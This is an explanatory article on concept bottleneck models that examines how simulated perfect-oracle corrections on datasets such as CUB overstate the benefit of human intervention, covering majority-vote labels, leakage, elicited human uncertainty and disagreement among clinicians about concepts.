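# Correcting concept-based models with real human answers instead of simulated perfect ones

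## Concept bottleneck models and the usual test of human correction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are features that people have words for, such as whether a bird has a striped chest or whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A person looking at the same picture can overwrite an estimate they disagree with, and the model then recomputes its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and presented this kind of correction as a main reason to use such a model. Two-step models for face and animal recognition had existed since at least 2009, but they did not use end-to-end neural networks, which learn to go straight from pixels to answer and soon overtook them in accuracy.

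Most of the evidence that correction helps comes from simulations, where experimenters take the correct concept values from the dataset instead of asking people. A real user can be unsure or wrong, or can leave the model's mistake uncorrected. Five years after the original paper, Sinha and Zhang (2025) still considered the effectiveness of human interventions an open question in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

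### From picture to label

A CBM consists of two functions. The concept predictor g takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns k numbers, one per concept. For yes-or-no concepts, each number is usually a probability. The label predictor f predicts the label from those k numbers alone, so the whole prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)).

Suppose a model tells two bird species, A and B, apart by two concepts. Its label predictor computes

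score = 2 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 1.5

and puts the score through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns any number into a probability, here the probability of species A. For one photograph g returns 0.2 for striped chest and 0.9 for white throat. The score is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.2, the probability of A is 0.45, and the model answers B. The bird is in fact an A, with a striped chest and a white throat.

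An intervention replaces one of the k numbers with a value v from outside the model and runs f again:

ỹ = f(ĉ₁, …, ĉⱼ₋₁, v, ĉⱼ₊₁, …, ĉₖ), where ĉ = g(x).

Setting striped chest to 1 raises the score to 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4 and the probability of A to 0.80, so the answer changes to A. Correcting the throat instead, from 0.9 to 1, raises the probability only to 0.48, and the answer stays B. Because f is linear, a correction changes the score by the concept's weight times the size of the error.

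Koh and colleagues stress that the correction changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself. The correction can help even if the concept doesn't cause the label, as long as the concept predicts it.

How f learned its job also matters. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from g's predictions.
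- In joint training, both learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count against label errors.

Only the independent f was trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. The other two were trained on g's outputs, which follow a different distribution, so replacing an output with the true value can make their predictions worse.

### Concept embeddings and leakage

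A single number per concept carries little information, and accuracy suffers when the list of concepts lacks something the label depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept with vectors instead. For each concept, their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p̂ that the concept is present. The label predictor f receives the mixture p̂c⁺ + (1 − p̂)c⁻. An intervention sets p̂ to 1 or 0. If the CEM gave a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, the correction replaces 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ with c⁺. Both vectors depend on the picture, so f still receives details of it after the correction. To prepare f for corrections, the researchers also intervene at random during training. This procedure, called RandInt,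 sets each p̂ to its true label with a fixed probability, 0.25 in their experiments.

Those extra details are a case of leakage, in which the concept outputs carry information about the label beyond what the concepts contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's representation of concept i thus carries more information about the label Y than the true concept does. A second form of leakage concerns information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard leakage about the label as present in CEMs by design, but plain probabilities can leak too, since f can exploit the difference between 0.2 and 0.3. *If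 Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name inside the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". There are also signs of leakage on the standard benchmark, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), classifiers given each photograph's true concept annotations name the right species only about 37 percent of the time, while published CBMs typically exceed 70 percent.

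Correcting a concept in a leaky model can lower the model's accuracy, because overwriting the concept's number also deletes any other information the number carried. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect using computer-drawn robots whose concepts were known exactly. One CBM had learned from concept labels supplied by another AI model, CLIP. When the researchers replaced all the concepts it was unsure of with true values, its accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they only rounded their models' own concept predictions to 0 or 1, which corrects no errors.

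Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage does not have to do this damage. On a version of CUB cut down to 22 concepts, a deliberately leaky model with 500 extra unlabelled channels reached 73.3 percent before any correction, against 47.6 percent for a CBM with very little leakage. The leaky model still improved with corrections, but this required an extra training term that penalises wrong labels when every concept is set to its true value. RandInt works on the same principle. This is decent evidence that leaky models can respond well to correction, though they have to be trained on perfect answers to do so.

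### The simulated test

Koh and colleagues had in mind a radiologist or a birder who fixes the model's mistakes. In that person's place they put what they call an oracle, which can look up the true value of any concept for a test image. The test runs like this:

1. Train the CBM and take test images that carry concept labels as well as the final label.
2. Choose an order in which to correct the concepts.
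3. For every test image, copy the dataset's value for the first concept over the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was wrong.
4. Recompute the label with f and measure accuracy over the whole test set.
5. Add the second concept, then the third, and plot accuracy against the number corrected.

For the photograph of species A above, the plot would have three points, for zero, one and two corrections. The model is wrong with no corrections and right with both, when it gives species A a probability of 0.82. With one correction, the outcome depends on whether the chest or the throat is corrected first.

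On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every image. To choose that order, they corrected each concept alone on held-out data and ranked the concepts by how much the prediction improved. On CUB, they chose the order at random and corrected related concepts in groups, so one query about wing colour set the values for "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colours. The corrected values were class-level labels, decided by majority vote over all photographs of a species.

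In the bird test, the sequential and joint models' f takes logits as input, which are the scores before they are converted to probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so the researchers instead used the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". For body parts hidden in the photograph, they describe leaving the model's prediction unchanged in the main text, but setting the concept to 0 in the appendix.

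The results supported CBMs. The knee dataset holds 36,369 X-rays, which radiologists had graded for severity of arthritis, with the grades converted to a scale from 0 to 3. It has ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, which has 112 concepts, the three kinds of CBM misidentified between 19.9 and 24.3 percent of the birds before correction, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. Correction improved accuracy substantially, though a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The researchers note that because the order was random, many queries were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The independently trained model benefited most on both datasets. On the X-rays, however, a joint model that had put too little weight on getting its concepts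 right became slightly worse when the researchers supplied the correct concept values.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results "still optimistic" because the test assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. They saw the X-ray results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful human studies.

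Researchers have kept using the test despite the caveats. Skirzyński and colleagues list the datasets used in 123 CBM papers published since 2020, and 72 of those papers used CUB. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues corrected random groups of concepts with ground-truth values and plotted accuracy, averaged over five runs, against the number of groups. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on CUB with up to 110 corrected concepts, in which two rival models got worse. *TRACE* (2026) applies the test to brain tumour scans. Corrections made in order of importance helped, but random ones, though equally accurate, pushed performance below the uncorrected baseline once they covered more than two concepts, because fixing one of several linked measurements leaves the set inconsistent.

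Some papers use the term "human intervention" although no human takes part. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the intervention adds the top-ranked concept of the correct class to a text description of the image, for a gain of 12.2 to 13.8 points. Choosing that concept requires already knowing the correct class, so a person who could do it wouldn't need the model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) stays closer to the original test. Edits based on each image's concept labels raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 81.74 to 87.06 percent, whereas accuracy with shuffled labels was 81.08 percent. This control shows that the gain depends on what the concepts mean and doesn't come just from increasing their values.

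### What the test takes for granted

Copying in the dataset's labels amounts to simulating a person of a rather special kind:

- The person notices the error. The oracle overwrites every concept on its list. A user who faces 112 estimates has to spot that 0.2 for striped chest is off, and then has to bother to change it.
- The person can see the true value. Koh and colleagues made an allowance for hidden body parts, but a chest can be in the frame and still be too blurred or shaded to judge.
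- The person is certain. The oracle answers 0 or 1, never "probably striped".
- The person answers consistently. The same photograph gets the same answer each time, whoever looks at it. The crowdworkers who annotated CUB did not manage this: for the same species some chose a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one.
- The person means by the concept what the model means. This is a mild assumption for a white throat and a strong one for "time pressure" in an email, a concept that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, in a task they chose partly because judging its concepts involves some subjectivity.

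The caveat in the original paper covers mistakes by the expert and differences between birds of the same species, but not users who never intervene.

Even a person who met all five conditions could correct only the concepts on the list. In the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, 40 percent of the test robots had a type of foot that the list didn't include. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77 percent of those robots correctly and 92 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy was about two percentage points below that of an ordinary network. When the list held exactly the concepts that determined the answer, the corrected CBM beat that network by about four points.

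The test also stops at the model's output. What it measures is model accuracy after intervention, the share of cases in which the recomputed label is correct. Skirzyński and colleagues write the benefit as a difference, which in the notation used here is

gain = P(f(corrected concepts) = y) − P(f(g(x)) = y).

Team accuracy is the share of cases in which a person using the model's help makes the correct final decision. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out that the original gain was measured automatically, so it was unknown whether it would carry over to people working with a model. Their group and Bogani and colleagues have since run studies with real users.

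The model's accuracy and the team's accuracy can differ in either direction. Suppose the bird is species A. One user sets striped chest to 1 and the model switches to A at 0.80, but the user distrusts it and writes down B, so the correction improves only the model's accuracy. Another user recognises the bird at once and writes down A without touching the concepts, so the team is right even though the model is still wrong. The baselines also differ, because the formula above compares the corrected model with the uncorrected one, whereas the model's value to a team depends on how often the person would have been right alone.

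## What the simulated oracle's labels contain

When the simulated oracle corrects "striped chest" on a CUB photograph, it copies in a class-level label, which describes the bird's species. The majority vote behind that label removes some of the crowdworkers' mistakes, but it also adds information that nobody could get from the photograph alone.

### From crowdworkers' answers to 112 concepts

For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr, about 60 for most species. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then described each bird by answering 28 questions based on a bird-identification website. The questions offer 312 possible answers, including 15 for belly colour, and each answer became a yes-or-no attribute such as "red belly".

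Five workers marked the position of the body parts in each photograph, but each attribute annotation came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, according to Koh and colleagues. These workers also rated their certainty on a four-point scale, from "not visible" to "definitely". Wah and colleagues themselves warned that attributes are more open to error and subjective judgement than species names.

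These answers about individual photographs are instance-level labels. Koh and colleagues turned them into class-level labels in three steps:

1. For each species and attribute, they counted the share of photographs whose worker had marked the attribute as present.
2. If the share was above 50 percent, they set the attribute to 1 for every photograph of the species, and otherwise to 0.
3. They dropped every attribute that was then present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312.

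An attribute that 51 percent of the workers saw gets the same value after the vote as one that 99 percent saw. The guide to the files of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* lists these percentages for every species, so soft labels were available from the start. Votes can also split between similar answers. Suppose for 60 photographs of one species, 27 workers tick only "red belly", 24 tick only "rufous belly" and 9 tick something else. Neither colour passes 50 percent, so the class-level labels mark both as absent, although 51 of the 60 workers saw a reddish belly.

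### Concepts as a code for the species

Every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values, even when some of the bird's parts are not visible. If most photographs of a species show grey legs, a close-up of the head also gets the label "grey legs". Koh and colleagues allowed for hidden parts during testing but ignored visibility during training, so their concept predictor learned to predict leg colour even when the legs were not in the picture. A person looking at the close-up could supply the leg colour only by first recognising the species, which the model is meant to predict.

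All images of a species have the same labels, and each of the 200 species has its own combination of 112 values, so the full list of values is enough to look up the species in a table. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) corrected every concept on CUB, and the error fell to 0 percent. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with concept labels for each image, correcting every concept left an error of about 29 percent. Concepts missing from SkinCon's list may explain part of that gap. But the perfect score on CUB follows from how the labels were constructed, so it's weak evidence that the concepts themselves are informative.

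The species also determines the concept labels, so a model that recognises the species from any cue can fill in all 112 correctly without checking any of them in the picture. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues got about 97 percent of the labels right. This does not show that the models read the pictures well, because the crowdworkers who looked at the pictures agree with the same labels far less often.

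### How well the labels match the photographs

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew and colleagues, October 2026) compared the worker's answer with the class-level label for every pair of an image and a concept, and found that the two match on about 82 percent of pairs. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82 percent on the usual measure of concept accuracy. To score much higher, a model has to guess concepts from the species.

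Even 82 percent flatters the labels, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Shin and colleagues put the share of zeros in CUB at 80 percent, so someone who answered "absent" every time would match the class-level labels almost as often as the workers do. The audit also found that in 64 to 65 percent of the mismatches the worker saw the concept and the class-level label denies it. Combining these figures from the two papers gives a rough breakdown of 100 image-concept pairs:

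| | Class-level label "present" | Class-level label "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker saw the concept | 14 | 12 |
| Worker did not see it | 6 | 68 |

When a worker reported seeing a feature, the class-level label matched the report in 14 of 26 cases. In the other 12, the simulated oracle would overwrite a model's prediction that agreed with the worker.

Saralajew and colleagues trace the mismatches to three causes. Some features of the species are hidden in the photograph, especially details of the wings and tail. Birds of one species also differ by sex and plumage, so the majority vote mislabels some that don't look like most of their species. Finally, some workers made mistakes. One photograph in the audit shows little more than a bird's head, yet the worker described the body and tail.

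The workers' most confident answers match the class-level labels only slightly better than their answers overall. Answers marked "definitely" make up about 55 percent of all pairs, and 84 percent of them agree with the labels. If careless guesses caused most of the mismatch, agreement among these answers should be much higher. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural, and the result mostly supports them. It can't rule out confident mistakes, though, since a worker can be sure that a rufous belly is red.

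### Why 37.5 percent is not a ceiling

The figure of about 37 percent in the previous section comes from the same audit and applies to classifiers given only the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues tried logistic regression, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees. The neural network did best, with 37.5 percent accuracy, while guessing would give 0.5 percent. The researchers left out the class-level labels because a classifier could memorise the table of 200 rows.

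Published CBMs exceed 70 percent, but that doesn't prove that they cheat. One worker's mistake can make the classifier choose the wrong species, so more careful annotations of the same concepts would probably allow higher accuracy. The workers' answers are also only yes or no, whereas a model can measure how bold the stripes are in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues therefore call 37.5 percent the centre of a reference band. Keeping only the answers marked "definitely" to reduce noise lowers accuracy to about 25 percent, because it leaves the classifier with much less information.

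To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, they restricted how much of the image a model could use for each concept. They trained models to predict only the concepts, using class-level labels, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores. This classifier reached 72 percent accuracy with an ordinary network, whose features can draw on the whole image. Accuracy fell to 43 percent when each score could depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch, and to 32 and 16 percent with patches 17 and 9 pixels wide.

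Part of this decline occurred because the restricted models predicted the concepts less accurately. Small patches can't show the shape of a wing, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8 percent with the ordinary network to 90.4 percent with the largest patches. The restricted models also used a different type of network, which may have contributed. Still, species accuracy fell by 29 points while concept accuracy fell by about 5, which suggests that the concept scores of ordinary models contain a lot of information from elsewhere in the picture.

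### When a truthful correction misleads the model

This matters for corrections because the label predictor f learns how to use each concept score from the scores or labels in its training data. If the score for "striped chest" tracks the look of the bird's head, f learns to use it as general evidence for a species. A person who checks the chest and enters a new value then gives f different information from what it learned to use.

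The audit contains two signs that this happens. In the model restricted to 33-pixel patches, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's strongest response lay near the right body part. After training on class-level labels, it did in 80 percent of cases for head concepts but only 18 percent for body concepts. The model had often used the head, which identifies the species well, to predict features of the rest of the bird.

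Blurring the relevant body part changed an ordinary CEM's predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, but the displayed concept values had almost nothing to do with the change. The predicted probability of the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than after blurring a random area.

Class-level labels can cause problems even when f treats the concepts exactly as named. In the two-concept model from the previous section, the score is 2 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 1.5. Suppose the photograph shows a young bird of species A that has a white throat but no stripes yet. A user who truthfully enters 0 for the chest and 1 for the throat gets a score of −0.5, so the probability of A is 0.38 and the model incorrectly predicts B. The simulated oracle enters 1 for the chest because most birds of species A have stripes. This false label raises the probability of A to 0.82, and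 the model correctly predicts A.

Shin and colleagues found a case of this in CUB. Most photographs of the black tern show black underparts, but some show white ones. When the underparts are white, the model tends to reach the right species if it wrongly predicts that they are black, and the correct value can lead it to the wrong species. The researchers worry about the same effect with sensitive concepts. If most physicians in a dataset were white, a model trained on majority-voted labels might recognise an Asian person as a physician only if it misjudged their race, though they concede that this example may be somewhat exaggerated.

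It remains unclear how often truthful corrections mislead a model in practice. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether concept scores respond to the evidence a person would inspect, which is a precondition for interventions, but they did not test interventions themselves.

### Testing the case for majority voting

The vote is meant to cancel out individual mistakes. If 60 workers each describe the same feature on a different bird, and each is independently right three times out of four, the majority will be wrong less than once in ten thousand votes. This assumes that all 60 birds share the feature. Koh and colleagues consider that mostly true of CUB, except where parts are hidden or the birds differ by sex or age.

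Simulated correction on CUB also depends on the vote. When Shin and colleagues used the workers' original answers instead of the voted labels, correcting concepts at random did not reduce the error, nor did starting with the concepts the model was least sure of. Starting with the model's largest mistakes, which requires knowing the true values in advance, reduced the error for about ten concepts, after which it began to rise.

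Another experiment by Shin and colleagues shows that this failure can occur without noise from the workers. They generated artificial data in which the true concept values varied within each class and the inputs followed those values. The corrections were accurate by construction, yet they became less effective as the variation grew. A simulation without the vote may therefore fail because the workers were wrong, because birds of one species really differ, or both.

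In the audit, CBMs and CEMs trained on the workers' individual answers matched those answers on about 80 percent of test pairs and the class-level labels on 84 percent. Training may have averaged out the workers' mistakes and brought the models close to the majority view, which would support the vote more directly. But a model that always answered "absent" would show the same pattern, agreeing with the class-level labels on 80 percent of pairs and, on the rough breakdown above, with the workers on 74 percent. So would a model that recognised the species and reported its typical features.

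The location test is evidence against using the vote. If the workers' answers differed from the class-level labels only through mistakes, training on them should have made the model worse at learning where each concept is. The share of correctly placed responses did fall for head concepts, from 80 to 59 percent, but it rose for body concepts, from 18 to 46 percent, and across all concepts, from 42 to 48 percent. The workers' answers therefore contain information about what is visible in each photograph, and the vote removes it.

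On this evidence, majority voting is a sensible way to train a species classifier from unreliable annotations, but a poor way to simulate a person, because a person answers about the particular bird they see. The workers' own answers are closer to what a user would enter, but they include individual workers' mistakes.

### Problems in other datasets

CUB has an unusually large influence on the field, but other widely used datasets have similar problems. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers and recorded four kinds of problem among the ten most used datasets. Annotations can be noisy, or they can be missing, as when a worker marks a part as not visible. Concepts can be subjective. Some datasets also lack a clear use case, so correcting their concepts would serve no obvious practical purpose.

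| Dataset | Task | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective | No clear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | no | no | yes | no |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
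| OAI | Knee arthritis | 6 | could not check | yes | no | no |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | Material textures | 4 | no | no | yes | yes |

Every dataset has at least one problem, and the three most popular datasets all have noisy annotations and no clear use. The table doesn't show how serious each problem is, so a dataset with one "yes" isn't necessarily better than a dataset with three. Subjective concepts are the most common problem and, unlike the others, may remain even with better annotation. Two careful dermatologists can disagree about a pattern in a mole, and an oracle with a single stored answer can't represent that disagreement.

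Skirzyński and colleagues add that many researchers now let language models choose and label the concepts, which introduces noise that is hard to measure. Researchers often check such labels against CUB. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tests whether an AI model annotates images better when it also gets reference pictures of the concept. The paper scores the annotations against CUB's "ground-truth" labels, though it also calls those labels "very noisy". Its defence is that a relative improvement is meaningful even when the absolute scores aren't. That's reasonable as long as the label errors don't favour either condition.

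Medical labels have gaps too. In the knee X-ray dataset (OAI in the table), two radiologists graded the overall severity of each knee's arthritis and the narrowing of the joint space, and a third helped settle certain disagreements. A single radiologist judged the other eight of the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues used, such as bone spurs, and only in participants who had reached a certain severity grade in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered 0, assuming they had none of these features. Those labels therefore follow from the diagnosis, much as CUB's labels follow from the species. The zeros also made the two lowest severity grades almost impossible to tell apart by the concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades.

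## How people express uncertainty and how the model reads it

A stored label is either 0 or 1, but a person looking at the photograph may think the chest is probably striped, or may not be able to see it. The model accepts only numbers, so its designers have to decide in advance which number stands for "probably" and which for "I can't see it". Their choice can change the predicted species even if the person's opinion stays the same.

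### What people answer when they can give probabilities

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked people how sure they were about the birds in CUB. They recruited 89 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and gave each two photographs. For each photograph, participants answered all 28 questions from the original dataset, on wing colour, beak shape and so on. The researchers released the resulting 4,984 answers (89 × 2 × 28) as a dataset called CUB-S.

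The interface, UElic, showed the photograph, one question and all the possible answers. Participants selected the answers they found plausible and dragged a bar to rate each one's probability from 0 to 100. Answers they did not select counted as 0. Someone unsure about the colour of a bird's belly could give 70 to red, 30 to rufous and leave the other 13 colours unselected.

The photographs came from CUB's test set. About half showed birds that CBMs and CEMs had misidentified in each of four training runs, so they were harder for models than CUB as a whole, and perhaps for people too.

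The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50. Collins and colleagues attribute the 0s and 100s to rounding. The bars started at 50, so a recorded 50 can mean that the participant saw an even chance or left the bar where it was.

The bars for one question did not have to add up to 100. Most participants averaged close to 100, but a significant number regularly exceeded it. Exceeding 100 can be sensible for a colour question, since a wing can be both black and white. Totals stayed close to 100 for eye colour but varied much more for the colour of the upperparts.

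Participants also gave a substantial share of their probability to attributes missing from the standard models. Koh and colleagues had dropped 200 of the 312 attributes as too rare. If a user gives 100 to a colour that isn't on the model's list, every colour on the list gets 0 and the model loses the informative part of the answer.

### How confidence compares with correctness

To measure calibration, Collins and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups a person's answers by stated probability and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its attributes that were really present:

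ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share present in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a participant rates 20 attributes at 90, but only 12 of them are present. The gap in that group is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the same participant rates 80 absent attributes at 0, the overall error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06. This is low even though 40% of the attributes rated at 90 were absent.

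This happened to some extent in CUB-S. Most participants scored as reasonably well calibrated, but Collins and colleagues note that easy zeros for rare attributes such as "purple" helped their scores. A few participants were very poorly calibrated.

The errors also followed a pattern. Attributes that participants gave a small probability were present more often than stated, and attributes they gave a large probability were present less often. Collins and colleagues suspect that people save effort by selecting one or two plausible answers, leaving the rest at 0, and rounding "almost certain" up to 100. Participants rarely selected the obscure colour name "buff", for instance, even when it fitted. The researchers see some hope in this because a model could learn to correct predictable errors.

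The reference for these scores was the average of the original CUB annotations for each species, which Collins and colleagues call a suitable approximation but not definitive ground truth. A participant who looks at a young bird without stripes and gives 0 to "striped chest" counts as wrong if most birds of the species have stripes. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from the reference, but not all of it. The researchers checked answers by hand and found real mistakes, such as a badly calibrated answer about wing shape when the wing was partly hidden.

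When several participants described the same photograph, their answers varied considerably, especially for difficult concepts such as wing shape and wing pattern. Participants did not have to be bird experts, so specialists might do better.

### Clinicians disagree about concepts too

Studies of agreement often report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

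κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists examined magnified photographs of 204 skin lesions. Their agreement on whether a lesion was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, had a kappa of 0.91. They also recorded seven visual features of the kind a CBM would use as concepts. Kappa for these features ranged from 0.67 for branching blood vessels to 0.14 for pigment network, a net-like pattern that counts against the diagnosis. On average, two dermatologists differed on at most one feature for 128 of the 204 lesions.

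One of the four dermatologists caused much of the disagreement. For pigment network, kappa was about 0.1 between this dermatologist and each of the others, but 0.59 or more between any two of the other three. The effect of a correction can therefore depend a lot on which doctor is using the model. Silva-Clavería and colleagues suggest one reason why dermatologists agree less on features than on the diagnosis: they look for clear signs of cancer and, having found them, may miss subtler signs they don't need.

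This is awkward for CBMs, which compute the diagnosis from features the doctor supplies. These four doctors disagreed on the features but almost always agreed on the diagnosis.

Similar disagreement occurs in other hospitals and with other diseases. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five dermatologists judge 200 lesions, about half of them melanomas. Kappa was 0.55 for the feature they agreed on most, shiny white streaks, and 0.05 for the one they agreed on least, structureless brown areas. Most values were between 0.3 and 0.5.

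Experience helps people agree somewhat more. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, six people read detailed scans of skin tumours. The three experienced readers agreed with each other more than the three novices did on all ten image features, but the difference was often modest. For the most consistent feature, kappa was 0.63 among novices and 0.77 among experienced readers.

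Some low kappas exaggerate how much observers disagree. When nearly every case shows a feature, chance agreement is so high that a few differences lower kappa. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, observers examining mouth tissue agreed completely about unusually dark cell nuclei in 91 percent of cases, yet kappa was only 0.33. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this effect, was 0.94. For dividing cells above the lowest layer of the tissue, observers agreed completely in just 28 percent of cases, and both measures were low.

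Simple percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. In *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a single dermatologist labeled each image for 48 concepts, and two others then independently labeled 956 images. *SkinCon* reports 94 percent agreement overall and 92 percent on the larger of the dataset's two image collections. But images in that collection have only 3.11 of the 48 concepts on average, according to *DermKG* (2026). If the percentage counts all 48 concepts, someone who marked nothing on any image would agree with about 93.5 percent of the labels. The 92 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that two dermatologists would mark the same concepts as present. In a separate check, a dermatologist who could see the existing labels accepted 97.6 percent of them, but people tend to accept labels they are shown.

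Even full agreement would not prove the experts right. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin. Erythema, or reddening, is harder to see on dark skin. For the same disease, the odds of an erythema label on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If half the photographs of light skin had the label, about 15 percent of those of dark skin would.

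Li and colleagues suspect that the annotator missed some of the redness, but they could not confirm it. Among images that SkinCon labels as free of redness, captions checked by other dermatologists did not mention redness more often for dark skin. That test was weak because it had only 109 images and the dermatologists had seen the same photographs, so they may have missed the same signs. A clinician who corrects a model from the photograph alone may miss them too. In that case, asking for probabilities won't help, because people can't report doubt about something they haven't noticed.

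### From confidence words to numbers

Dragging bars takes time, so many datasets record confidence as a word. The original CUB workers could choose "guessing" or "probably" instead of "definitely", and neither of those answers converts directly to 0 or 1.

No number is obviously correct for "probably", but published agreement rates allow a rough check. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that 84 percent of "definitely" answers match the class-level labels, compared with 82 percent of all answers, so the less certain answers must match about 80 percent of the time. The small difference may be due as much to the labels as to the workers, but it doesn't support the natural choice of assigning 1 to "definitely" and something much lower to the rest.

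Collins and colleagues tried a range of values for "probably" and found that the choice could change a CEM's accuracy dramatically. The effect is smaller in the running example, where the model starts from 0.2 for striped chest and 0.9 for white throat. Reading "probably striped" as 0.9 gives species A a probability of 0.77, and reading it as 0.6 gives 0.65. The model predicts A either way, since any value above 0.3 is enough. With 200 species to choose from, more predictions are close enough for the choice of value to change the answer.

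A second problem arises when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a user ticks "red" for the belly and says "probably", which the designers read as 0.7. The remaining doubt of 0.3 has to go somewhere. Collins and colleagues distinguish two readings:

- Broad doubt covers every option. Red gets 0.7, and each of the other 14 colours gets 0.3.
- Narrow doubt covers only a few options. Red gets 0.7, rufous gets 0.3, and the other colours get 0.

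Under the broad reading, the values add up to 0.7 + 14 × 0.3 = 4.9, as if the user expected about five colours on the belly. But the user may have been quite sure that the belly wasn't blue. Collins and colleagues found that assuming broad doubt could substantially reduce the benefit of an intervention, probably because it makes people seem less sure than they are. The narrow reading avoids this but requires guessing which alternatives the user had in mind, whereas in UElic the user states them directly with the bars.

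### Entering a probability directly

If the user gives a probability of 0.7 for the striped chest, the simplest encoding is 0.7 itself. The score becomes 2 × 0.7 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.8, and the probability of species A is 0.69. In a CEM, the same answer produces the mixture 0.7c⁺ + 0.3c⁻. If the label predictor takes logits, the input is instead ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Whether f handles 0.7 sensibly depends on its training. Independent training uses only 0s and 1s as inputs to f. A linear f, as in the example, will still treat 0.7 as seven tenths of the way from 0 to 1, but a more complicated network may behave less predictably between those values.

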